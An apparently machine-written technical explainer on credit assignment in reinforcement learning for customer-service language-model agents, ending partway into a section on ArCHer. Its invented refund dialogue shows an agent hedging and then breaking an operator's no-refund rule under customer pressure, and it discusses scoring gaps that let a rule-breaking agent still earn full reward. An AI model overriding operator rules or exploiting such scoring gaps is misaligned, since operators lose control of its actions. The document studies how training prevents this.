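# Turn-level credit assignment for rule violations in multi-turn dialogue reinforcement learning

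## Training an agent to keep a rule in simulated dialogue

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions led to a reward or penalty. In a conversation, this means dividing credit or blame among the agent's replies. For example, a company that uses a language model as its customer service agent gives it operator rules, which are instructions the agent must follow whatever the user asks, such as "no refunds later than 14 days after purchase". A persistent customer may ask for an exception over several turns until the agent gives in. An act or promise that the rule forbids is a violation, and the turn in which the agent commits it is the final concession.

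A few turns before breaking a rule, the agent may have written something like "let me see what I can do". This reply is a hedge, which breaks no rule but suggests that the agent might make an exception. Anyone training the agent to stop violating the rule has to decide how much of the penalty to assign to the hedge. Even a method that doesn't explicitly account for hedges distributes the penalty across the dialogue in some way.

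### The tasks and the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model completes a dialogue, a program scores it, and an optimization step adjusts the model's parameters to make replies from high-scoring dialogues more probable and replies from low-scoring ones less probable. The model is not given correct replies to copy. This training requires far more conversations than real customers could supply, so a second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer.

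Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a setting of this kind for testing agents, and other researchers have since taken it over for training. It covers two invented businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read or change the database only through tools, which are software functions such as one that registers the return of a delivered item. A written document sets out the operator rules. (Yao and colleagues call this document the domain policy, an unlucky name, since "policy" means something else in reinforcement learning.)

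The software enforces some rules itself. For example, it returns an error if a call names a payment method missing from the customer's profile. The agent has to enforce the others, and these are the rules a customer can talk it into breaking. For instance, the airline allows any cancellation within 24 hours of booking. After that, unless the airline cancelled the flight, an economy passenger needs travel insurance that covers the reason, regardless of membership status. The cancellation tool checks none of this, so if the agent calls it for an uninsured economy passenger who booked last week and has changed her mind, the cancellation goes through.

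The user simulator works from an instruction that the agent never sees. One instruction describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but would settle for whichever saves more money. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The simulator sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. Its words are sampled, so the same task yields a different dialogue on every run. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction over repeated trial runs until they found no ambiguity about what the final state of the database should be.

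When the simulator ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one correct outcome on file and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed (for Mei Davis, two dollar amounts). The agent receives a reward of 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, with no reward or penalty before the conversation ends.

This score detects some rule violations but misses others. Suppose a customer asks for a refund she isn't entitled to, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that issues the refund scores 0. An agent that promises the refund but never calls the tool has also broken the rules, yet it can still score 1 because the database is unchanged. An agent that hedges for six turns before refusing can also score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, in which an agent may process a return without first getting the customer's explicit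 confirmation, as the rules require, and still earn the full reward.

Later versions of the benchmark add more kinds of check. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a task may also require particular tool calls or test a plain-language assertion about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. An assertion that the agent never hinted at an exception would fit this format. τ²-Bench also gives some simulated users personas, but the "Hard" one is an anxious retired librarian who struggles with technical terms, not a customer who keeps pushing after a refusal. Much of the scoring still depends on the database. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes success on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench as a database check plus a check that the agent conveyed the essential information. In the banking tasks of *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra,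 the company behind all three versions, success depends on the right database updates and not on how "polished or convincing" the conversation sounds. The answer keys also have faults. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that the English original still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a fixed correct outcome. Such faults do more harm in training than in testing, because the agent learns from the wrong score.

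Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained an agent on the original tasks, 115 in retail and 50 in airline, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. Each time a task came up, they sampled eight attempts of at most 30 turns each. They dropped the check on the content of the agent's messages because they found that it interfered with learning correct tool use. The score therefore depends only on the outcome of the task, and the agent's messages affect it only through what they lead the customer, and later the agent itself, to do.

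### Turns, values and advantages

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or a piece of one. A turn is everything the agent produces between two user messages, including tool calls. Zhao and colleagues count this way, whereas τ²-Bench treats each tool call and each message as a separate action. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete dialogue sampled during training. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) points out that credit assignment in such dialogues is a problem at two levels: which turn mattered, and which tokens within that turn. The trouble with hedges is mainly at the turn level.

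The state of the dialogue at each turn consists of the conversation so far, the contents of the database and the simulator's private instruction. The agent sees only the operator rules, the messages and the results of its own tool calls. The agent's action is its whole next turn. Training changes the policy, which is the model's probability distribution over its next output, given what it has seen.

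The return from a turn is the sum of the rewards still to come. Textbooks usually shrink distant rewards by a discount factor. Without one, and with a single reward at the end of the dialogue, the return is the same at every turn. Comparing turns therefore requires averages over many possible continuations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, defines the value of a state, V(s), as the average return the policy would obtain from there on. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy as usual. The advantage is the difference between the two, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the current policy succeeds 60 percent of the time from some point in a dialogue, and would succeed 70 percent of the time after one particular reply, that reply has an advantage of 0.1.

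The words "carries on as usual" matter a good deal for hedges, because the advantage of a hedge depends on the policy and the customer as well as on the sentence itself. If an agent always refuses in the end, hedging first doesn't lower its database score unless the hedge pushes the dialogue past its turn limit. The same hedge may have a clearly negative advantage for an agent that tends to give way under pressure.

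Policy-gradient methods use the advantage to decide in which direction to push the probability of each action:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here J is the average return, θ the model's parameters, π the policy, and T the number of turns; s_t is the part of the state the agent can see at turn t, and a_t is what the agent then does. The calculation starts with a sample of dialogues. For every turn, it finds the small change in the parameters that would make that turn more probable and multiplies that change by the turn's advantage, so a negative advantage reverses it. It then adds up the results over each dialogue and averages across dialogues. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the turn's advantage applies to every token in it. Zhao and colleagues leave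 the customer's words and the tool results out of the calculation because the agent did not write them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate, because the true advantages are unknown. The basic method, REINFORCE, uses the observed return of the whole dialogue instead. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, reduces the variance of the estimate without biasing it. A failed dialogue then has a below-average return, so the update discourages every turn in it equally, including sound refusals. Over many dialogues these errors tend to cancel, since sound refusals also occur in successful dialogues, but each batch contains few dialogues. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Zhao and colleagues use, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. A turn-level critic, a learned model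 that predicts the final reward from the dialogue so far, is meant to give each turn its own advantage.

### A refund on day 35

The following dialogue is invented. Its rule resembles the airline's 24-hour limit, as τ-bench's own shop sets no deadline for returns.

A shop gives refunds within 14 days of purchase and makes no exceptions. Its refund tool does not check the purchase date. The rules also let the agent arrange a free repair under warranty. The user simulator plays a customer who bought a coffee grinder 35 days ago. Its private instruction is to get the money back and to keep pressing after a refusal.

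The customer asks for a refund. In turn 1 the agent looks up the order, sees the date, and explains that it cannot give a refund after 14 days. This is correct, but the agent does not mention the repair. The customer replies that the grinder has stopped working and that she was abroad for most of the month. In turn 2 the agent says it is sorry to hear that and adds, "Let me see what I can do." She answers that she has shopped there for years and that someone once made an exception for her. In turn 3 the agent writes that it would like to find a solution for a loyal customer, and asks which card she paid with. She threatens to dispute the charge and post a bad review unless she gets the money today. In turn 4 the agent calls the refund tool and tells her it has made a one-time exception.

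The customer's goal and the operator's rule require opposite endings here, however gently the agent words its refusal. In other cases, such as the return of Mei Davis's water bottle, they agree, and the agent earns its reward by doing what the customer asks. Refunding the grinder is much the same action, but it loses the reward because of a date in an order record. Training on requests like Davis's rewards a general habit of granting requests. If the reward also includes a rating of the customer's satisfaction, the incentive to give the refund is even stronger. Hedging is attractive under these conditions because it postpones the unwelcome part of the answer and brings no immediate penalty.

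A user's insistence can also be legitimate. The airline in τ-bench lets its agent offer certain passengers a travel certificate after a cancelled or delayed flight, but only if the passenger complains and explicitly asks for compensation. In such cases, the agent can honestly write "let me see what I can do". An agent that learned to treat every repeated request as attempted manipulation would wrongly refuse those passengers.

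### Four candidates for the turn at fault

When a dialogue like the one about the grinder ends in a violation, "the turn at fault" can be defined in at least four ways. If we make two assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, each definition gives a different turn.

| Candidate | Definition | In the refund dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Final concession | The turn in which the agent commits the violation | Turn 4: the agent issues the refund |
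| First hedge | The earliest turn that breaks no rule but suggests that the rule might bend | Turn 2: "Let me see what I can do" |
| Tipping turn | The turn after which a violation becomes much more likely than before | Turn 3: the agent asks about the card |
| Earliest correctable turn | The earliest turn at which a better reply would have prevented the violation | Turn 1: the agent refuses without offering the repair |

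The final concession and the first hedge can be found by reading the transcript, but the tipping turn and the earliest correctable turn depend on how the dialogue could have gone differently. To locate the tipping turn, one would restart the dialogue many times after each of the agent's turns and count the violations. The table is based on the assumptions that this agent usually recovers after "let me see what I can do", that it hardly ever recovers once it has asked about the card, and that the customer would have accepted a free repair if the agent had offered one in turn 1. If she had wanted only money, the earliest correctable turn might have been turn 2. If the agent always gave way after hedging, the tipping turn would be the first hedge.

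Restarting a dialogue from the middle is technically possible. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) treat the possible dialogues of a τ-bench task as a tree whose branches share long openings and diverge at a few critical points. They save the complete state at those points and resume from it with different customer messages. A search for the turn that led to a rule violation would have to vary or compare the agent's messages instead. Nakash et al. also warn that standard simulated customers are too cooperative.

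Failure attribution research, which studies where a multi-step AI system went wrong, has mostly looked for something like the earliest correctable turn. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistaken step a decisive error if correcting it turns failure into success, and they choose the earliest if there are several. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

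The result depends on what follows the replaced turn. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps as they were but adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. In the grinder example, an agent that had offered the repair in turn 1 would therefore also have behaved well in turns 2 to 4, so almost any early flaw would count as decisive. If the same policy instead continues from the corrected turn with its usual weaknesses, the correction only lowers the probability of a violation, and someone has to decide how large a reduction counts as prevention. Zhang's survey makes the general point that a different replacement, continuation or scoring rule defines a different quantity, even though all of these quantities are called "credit". Human judges have trouble as well. The three experts who labelled failures for Zhang and colleagues marked between 15 and 30 percent of their labels as uncertain.

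Some definitions rest on irreversibility instead. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run experiments at a laboratory bench, attributes a failed run to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed, and expressly sets aside the last visible symptom. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) looks for the action that puts the system into a state from which failure inevitably follows. Both definitions suit physical errors that can't be undone, such as a robot knocking over its apparatus. In the refund dialogue, the agent can still refuse in turn 4 whatever it wrote in turns 2 and 3, so failure is not inevitable until the refund goes out. Both definitions therefore attribute the failure to the final concession, which is an odd result because that concession is also the last visible symptom.

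It is also easy to define one turn and measure another. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) targets the earliest critical error but predicts it by choosing the step with the steepest drop in cumulative reward. If those step scores tracked the chance of a violation, this method would select the tipping turn. In the grinder example, that is turn 3, two turns after the earliest correctable one.

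The final concession, the refund in turn 4, is the easiest target for a penalty because a program can find it by checking the refund log against the order date. A local penalty, which applies only to the tokens of that turn, could then make the refund less probable. The central question is whether this penalty misses the earlier hedging. If the agent learns to refuse in turn 4 every time, its hedges no longer lead to violations, but they still mislead the customer. If it learns to refuse only most of the time, each hedge may again leave it facing a customer who has some reason to expect a refund. A trajectory-level reward, which applies one score for the whole dialogue equally to every turn, would penalize the hedges in turns 2 and 3, but it would penalize the refusal in turn 1 just as much.

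## What a whole-dialogue reward and a local penalty teach about an early hedge

Over many dialogues, a trajectory-level reward separates a hedge from a sound refusal, because dialogues with a hedge end in violations more often. We can use a simplified version of the refund dialogue to work out how many dialogues that takes and what changes when the penalty applies to only one turn.

### REINFORCE and GRPO

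REINFORCE samples N dialogues, scores each one, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here R_i is the total reward of dialogue i, T_i its number of turns, and b the baseline. The same number, R_i − b, multiplies every turn of the dialogue. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) explains why subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of the agent's possible replies at any turn add up to 1, so making some replies more probable makes others less probable by the same total. If b is the same for all these replies, its effects cancel on average.

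*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematics problems. The method samples a group of G outputs from the same prompt (here, G dialogues from the same customer task) and gives trajectory i the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

GRPO then applies this advantage to every token of the trajectory. It also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

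Dividing by the standard deviation matters when violations are rare. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a smaller deviation within the group makes the advantages larger. If one dialogue in a group of eight contains a violation and scores −1, and the other seven comply and score 0, their differences from the average are −0.875 and +0.125. After the division, these become −2.65 and +0.38. The original GRPO objective also divides each trajectory's contribution by its length in tokens, so the same hedge or violation gets half the weight in a dialogue twice as long.

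### The refund example in numbers

Suppose that only two decisions in the dialogue matter. Early on, the agent hedges with probability 0.4 and otherwise refuses firmly. At the end, when the customer threatens a bad review, the agent either issues the refund or refuses. It issues the refund with probability 0.5 after a hedge and 0.1 after a firm refusal. Issuing the refund is a violation and scores −1, while refusing scores 0. These figures are illustrative, and we assume that the hedge itself raises the chance of a violation.

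The agent then breaks the rule in 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 of its dialogues, so its mean return is −0.26. With that mean as the baseline, a dialogue with a violation has an advantage of −1 + 0.26 = −0.74, and every other dialogue has +0.26. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would multiply both numbers by about 2.3.)

The true advantage of a hedge is the average return after it, −0.5, minus the overall average, −0.26, which gives −0.24. For a firm refusal, it is −0.1 + 0.26 = +0.16. Advantages at the last turn are calculated the same way, except that the average subtracted is −0.5 after a hedge and −0.1 after a firm refusal.

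| Early turn | Ending | Share of dialogues | Advantage applied to every turn | True advantage of the early turn | True advantage of the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Refund | 20% | −0.74 | −0.24 | −0.50 |
| Hedge | Refusal | 20% | +0.26 | −0.24 | +0.50 |
| Firm refusal | Refund | 6% | −0.74 | +0.16 | −0.90 |
| Firm refusal | Refusal | 54% | +0.26 | +0.16 | +0.10 |

Half of the dialogues with a hedge end in a refusal, and training on each of these makes the hedge more likely. In another 6 percent of all dialogues, an early firm refusal shares the penalty for a later refund. So about a quarter of all dialogues train the early turn in the wrong direction.

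On average, however, the whole-dialogue reward gives a hedge its true advantage, 0.5 × (−0.74) + 0.5 × 0.26 = −0.24. The estimate from a single hedge is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about twice the size of the effect. It takes about 17 dialogues with a hedge, or 43 in all, for the effect to reach twice its standard error. A trainer who knew the true advantages would get −0.24 from the first hedge.

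Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the trajectory-level signal at any turn into its parts:

$$R-\mathbb{E}[R]=\underbrace{R-Q(s,a)}_{\text{luck after the turn}}+\underbrace{A(s,a)}_{\text{the turn's own advantage}}+\underbrace{V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{position before the turn}}$$

Every dialogue in the example reaches the hedge turn in the same position, so the position before that turn adds nothing to the hedge's credit. Luck after the turn adds −0.5 or +0.5, which is enough to reverse the sign of that credit. At the last turn no luck remains, but an agent that has hedged is already in a position worth −0.5. If it now refuses, the refusal should get a credit of +0.5 but gets +0.26, because that credit still includes blame for the earlier hedge. Li and colleagues remove the effect of position by sampling several continuations from the same turn and comparing them only with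 one another.

Mishra and colleagues describe GRPO as biased in multi-turn settings because it subtracts the value of the opening position even at turns where the position has changed. With a single reward at the end, this bias affects a turn's advantage but not the average update. After a hedge, GRPO gives a refusal +0.26 instead of +0.5 and a refund −0.74 instead of −0.5. Both numbers are 0.24 too low, but the difference between them is still 1, and the average change in the probabilities depends on that difference.

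A more general result also favours scoring whole trajectories. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) fit a model of per-step rewards to the total scores of many trajectories, then pass those rewards to an algorithm that needs feedback on every step. They prove that total scores require only polynomially more data than step-by-step scores, provided the data cover the relevant choices well enough. An agent that hedges in every dialogue would fail this condition because it would supply no firm refusals for comparison. A polynomial increase can also be large. The error in their guarantee grows with the 3/2 power of the number of steps, so keeping the same guarantee for a dialogue twice as long may take eight times as many dialogues.

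Their method is also meant to recover each reward at the step where it arises, which in the refund example is the refund itself. The hedge would have a per-step reward of 0, so it would be blamed only if the algorithm also counted the rewards of later turns.

### Two meanings of "penalize the final concession"

A trainer can attach the −1 to the turn that issues the refund instead of to the whole dialogue. Whether the penalty then affects the earlier hedge depends on how the method computes advantages from rewards, which a one-line description of the method can easily omit.

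Many methods score a turn by adding up the rewards from that turn onward. The one in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) computes, for turn j of trajectory i,

$$R_{i,j}=\sum_{m=j}^{T_i}\gamma^{\,m-j}\,r_{i,m}$$

where r_{i,m} is the reward attached to turn m and γ is the discount factor. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant of GRPO for step-by-step rewards, which adds up later rewards without a discount. Under either rule the penalty travels backward. With γ = 0.9, a hedge four turns before the concession gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, of it. A local penalty is the same formula with γ = 0.

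For the grinder dialogue, with its refund in turn 4, the turns receive the following shares of the penalty before any baseline.

| Turn | Whole-dialogue reward, or backward sum with γ = 1 | Backward sum with γ = 0.9 | Local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: explains that no refund is possible | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2: "Let me see what I can do" | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3: asks which card she paid with | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
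| 4: issues the refund | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a discount, the backward sum matches the whole-dialogue reward in this dialogue because the refund comes in the last turn. If the dialogue continued after the refund, the backward sum would not penalize the later turns. With a discount, the hedge in turn 2 gets a larger penalty than the sound refusal in turn 1, but only because it is closer to the refund. If the agent had hedged first and then refused firmly, the refusal would get the larger penalty.

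Discounting also changes how long the agent takes. *GEM* (2025) presents a collection of training environments for language-model agents, including one where the agent guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the hidden number is larger or smaller. *GEM* reports that smaller discount factors led to fewer guesses, because a later success is worth less. On harder tasks, discounting can lower the success rate. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed tasks by roughly 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. The discounted agents had learned to skip steps that the harder tasks needed.

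Discounting creates the opposite incentive for a penalty. With γ = 0.9, a refund issued now incurs a penalty of 1, while a refund issued four turns later incurs a discounted penalty of 0.66. This makes it slightly attractive to delay the concession, which the agent can do by hedging. Neither paper trains with a penalty of this kind, but the effect follows directly from the formula and is a good reason to avoid discounting here.

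Ma and colleagues also tested how much the placement of credit matters. Their method reruns the task's checks after every tool-using turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share of checks passed. A comparison method added the same progress to the whole trajectory's score. Crediting the progress to the turns where it occurred raised completion on the standard test set by a further 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points.

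We can learn little about hedges from that result, because a hedge changes nothing in the database. In ProCredit's undiscounted formula, a turn that makes no progress gets the same credit as the turn after it, so a hedge would get the same credit as the agent's next turn. Ma and colleagues also use only checks that fail at the start of a task. A check such as "The refund log is empty" passes at the start, so a task in which the agent must do nothing would have no checks left.

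### If the agent never concedes

A local penalty is enough to prevent violations if training ends with an agent that never concedes, because that agent never breaks the rule, whatever it wrote earlier. The penalty also adds no noise to the training updates for the greeting, the order lookup or the hedge.

Before that endpoint, hedges still affect the violation rate. Suppose a local penalty halves both concession rates, to 0.25 after a hedge and 0.05 after a firm refusal, but leaves the hedging rate at 0.4. Violations fall from 0.26 to 0.13. If the agent also stopped hedging, they would fall to 0.05. Removing the hedges alone, at the original concession rates, would lower violations to 0.10, which is better than halving both rates.

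We can compare how strongly the two methods discourage each choice by giving every decision one parameter, the log-odds of the worse option. At the starting rates, a local penalty produces an expected gradient of −0.100 for conceding after a hedge, −0.054 for conceding after a firm refusal, and 0 for hedging. A whole-dialogue reward produces the same two figures for the concessions and −0.096 for hedging. On average, the whole-dialogue reward therefore discourages the concessions as strongly as the local penalty does, and it discourages hedging almost as strongly as conceding after a hedge.

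In a real model these decisions share parameters, so the zero does not describe the local penalty's full effect. Training the agent to refuse in turn 4 may also make it firmer in turn 2, or it may teach the agent to stay pleasant until turn 4 and then refuse. A local penalty on the concession does not favour either outcome.

The whole-dialogue reward discourages an early hedge only while hedging makes a later concession more likely. The hedge's advantage is −0.24, which is the negative of the gap between the concession rates after a hedge and after a firm refusal (0.4) times the share of dialogues without a hedge (0.6). Once the agent has halved both rates, the advantage is −0.12. It is zero once the rates are equal, including when the agent never concedes. If training removes the concessions first, any remaining hedges no longer affect the score, and removing them would take a penalty on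 the hedge itself, because neither kind of penalty on violations will do it.

### Routine turns and decision density

Most service dialogues contain more than two turns, and many of the extra ones have little to do with the rule. The agent asks for an order number, confirms an address, or reads out a delivery date. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) analyses how such turns affect training. It calls a turn routine if every reply the agent might give leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and critical otherwise. Decision density, written ρ, is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

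Whether a turn is routine depends on the agent. In the refund example, the choice between hedging and refusing is critical because hedging raises the chance of a violation from 0.1 to 0.5. For an agent that never concedes, the same choice is routine as far as the reward is concerned.

Routine turns add nothing to the average update because every possible reply has the same expected result, so the updates cancel. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason. In any one dialogue, however, a trajectory-level method still weights the routine replies by −0.74 or +0.26. The agent becomes less likely to reuse its wording when asking for the order number if the dialogue contained a violation, and more likely if the dialogue was compliant. These random updates change the same network that produces the hedges. A turn-level method with exact advantages would give each routine reply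 a weight of zero.

Pernot and Retault measure the cost with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. They hold the number of critical turns fixed and add routine ones. The average update of a trajectory-level method stays about the same size, while its variance grows in proportion to the total number of turns. With exact advantages, a turn-level method is unaffected. The ratio between the two methods therefore grows as

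$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{trajectory}}}=\Theta(\rho^{-1/2})$$

where Θ means "in proportion to, within constant bounds". If a dialogue has two critical turns and grows from 10 turns to 40, the decision density falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the lead of the turn-level method doubles. Length alone does not produce this effect, since a 40-turn dialogue in which every turn is critical has no routine turns to add noise. A customer who does little but press for a refund comes close to that case, as the agent may give way at any turn.

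The result rests on three assumptions. The signal from the critical turns must neither vanish nor explode as the dialogue gets longer. The agent must keep varying its routine replies, because a model that asks for the order number in the same words every time adds almost no noise. Trained models often become this repetitive. The trajectory advantages must also not collapse to zero, as they do when every dialogue in a GRPO group gets the same score. When the last two assumptions fail, trajectory-level training is less noisy than the formula predicts, so Pernot and Retault treat the formula as an upper limit on the gain from turn-level credit.

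In practice a turn-level method has to estimate the advantages, usually with a learned critic. If the critic's errors are random and add noise with variance σ² per turn, the ratio becomes

$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.02 and no error, this expression is about 7.1, and with σ² = 0.08 it drops to 3.2. Once σ² is much larger than ρ, reducing decision density further helps very little. The formula also excludes systematic errors. A critic that consistently rated hedges as harmless would push the update in the wrong direction, and more data would not correct it.

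Pernot and Retault tested the prediction in an artificial environment called Diluted Doors. The agent passes through four critical states, each with four doors, one of which is correct. Its reward at the end is the fraction of correct choices. Between the critical states are up to 50 routine states for every critical one, where every path the agent can choose leads to an equivalent place. The agent is a transformer with about 30,000 parameters. Before training, the signal-to-noise ratio with exact advantages was 2.3 times that of the trajectory-level method when there were no routine states, and 17.4 times when there were 50 per critical state. The fitted exponent was −0.508, and the predicted exponent was −0.5.

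The gain in actual training was much smaller. With no routine states, both methods needed between 76 and 78 updates to reach an average reward of 0.9. With the maximum number of routine states, the trajectory-level method needed about 225 updates, roughly twice the turn-level method's 102.

Comparing the methods by number of updates also understates how much computation the turn-level method needs. To estimate the advantages during training, it played out eight extra episodes from every state it visited, which comes to around 1,600 extra rollouts for the longest trajectories, which had 204 states. Pernot and Retault chose this procedure to control the quality of the estimates, not to train efficiently, but in a customer-service simulation every extra rollout means more calls to the model that plays the customer. They ran no experiments with language-model agents and did not measure decision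 density on real tasks. The proof and the toy environment establish the mechanism well, but the size of its effect in service dialogues is unknown.

### When no dialogue in the group breaks the rule

GRPO has a further problem with rare violations. If all the dialogues in a group get the same score, each score equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

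Groups with no violations become more common as training succeeds. At a violation rate of 26 percent, about 9 percent of groups of eight dialogues contain no violation. At 13 percent, a third contain none, and at 2 percent, about 85 percent (0.98⁸) contain none. The agent may hedge in dozens of these dialogues without the hedging being encouraged or discouraged. The average update is not wrong, because the remaining 15 percent of groups still carry the signal and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. But the trainer must generate all the dialogues even though few of them contribute to learning.

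The problem also occurs in mathematics training, where a group often contains only correct or only incorrect answers. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that 28 to 45 percent of training batches provided no signal at all. Across 245 training runs, how often this happened early on explained about 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so the correlation does not show how much of that variation the lost signal caused.

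Larger groups help, but even with the 64 outputs per question used in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, about 27 percent of groups would contain no violation at a 2 percent violation rate. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies, including DAPO, which discards groups with identical scores and samples new ones, and GRESO, which tries to predict which prompts will produce such groups and skips them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) states that DAPO requires each group to contain at least one correct and one incorrect output. For the refund task at a 2 percent violation rate, the trainer would have to sample about 54 dialogues, on average, to obtain one usable group of eight.

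He et al. propose a remedy that needs less computation and increased accuracy on mathematics problems by 4 to 6 percentage points. When too many groups contain only identical scores, they include invented scores when calculating each group's average and standard deviation, so that the real scores no longer equal the average. In a group of correct answers the invented scores are lower, so every real answer gets a positive advantage. They acknowledge that this biases the update. For mathematics the bias is fairly harmless, since it reinforces correct solutions. But suppose that a compliant refund dialogue scores 1 and a violation 0, and that 85 percent of groups contain no violation. Their formulas would then give all eight dialogues in each of those groups an advantage of about +0.8, and every hedge in them would become more probable.

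## Turn-level critics and ArCHer

A turn-level critic can give a hedge a negative advantage even when no dialogue in the current batch violates the rule, because its parameters retain what it learned from earlier batches. If hedges led to violations in those batches, the critic's prediction of the final reward drops after a hedge, even if the agent then refuses.

### How a critic divides the penalty

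In the simplified refund example, an exact critic predicts a final reward of −0.26 at the start of the dialogue and −0.5 after a hedge. If the agent then issues the refund, the reward is −1. Each turn's advantage is the change in predicted reward, so the hedge gets −0.24 and the refund gets −0.5. These sum to −0.74, the advantage that a trajectory-level reward would give to each turn.

The parts always add up to the whole, because each turn's change starts from the prediction at which the previous one ended:

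$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=R-V(s_1)$$

Here V(s_{T+1}) stands for the reward the dialogue actually received. If the agent hedges and then refuses, the hedge still gets −0.24, the refusal gets +0.5, and the total is +0.26.

In a real dialogue, s_{t+1} also contains the customer's next message, so a single change in the prediction partly depends on how she happened to reply. The prediction falls further if she answers a hedge with a threat than if she thanks the agent. The advantage of the hedge is the average change over her possible replies.

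### Temporal-difference learning

The simplest way to train a critic is Monte Carlo regression, which moves every prediction in a dialogue toward the reward that the dialogue finally received. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead moves each prediction toward the next one, plus any reward received in between. The gap between the two is the TD error:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

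Suppose a new critic predicts 0 everywhere and trains repeatedly on the grinder dialogue, where the agent issues the refund in turn 4. For simplicity, suppose also that each update moves a prediction all the way to its target. On the first pass, only the prediction just before turn 4 changes to −1, because no other turn leads directly to a penalty. On the second pass, the prediction before turn 3 also becomes −1, because the prediction after it is now −1. The prediction before turn 2 changes on the third pass, and the one before turn 1 on the fourth. In practice, each update moves a prediction only part of the way, and dialogues with different endings give it different targets, so it settles near an average such as −0.5.

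TD learning is less noisy than Monte Carlo regression. In the refund example, the Monte Carlo target for the opening prediction is either −1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Once the later predictions are accurate, the TD target is either −0.5 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.20. However, any error in the later predictions spreads to the earlier ones.

Many training methods mix the two approaches through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds a share of the later TD errors to each turn's own:

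$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. With an exact critic and no discount, it changes the hedge's credit in the refund example as follows.

| λ | Hedge, then refund | Hedge, then refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | −0.69 | +0.21 |
| 1 | −0.74 | +0.26 |

The average is −0.24 in every row. At 0.9, however, the credit a hedge receives in a single dialogue is almost the same as under a trajectory-level reward, because the estimate again includes most of the randomness from later turns. A method can therefore use a turn-level critic and still reward a hedge whenever the agent goes on to refuse.

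### ArCHer step by step

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), short for Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure, combines a TD critic for whole utterances with a policy-gradient method for tokens. Zhang credits it with pioneering hierarchical multi-turn training for language-model agents.

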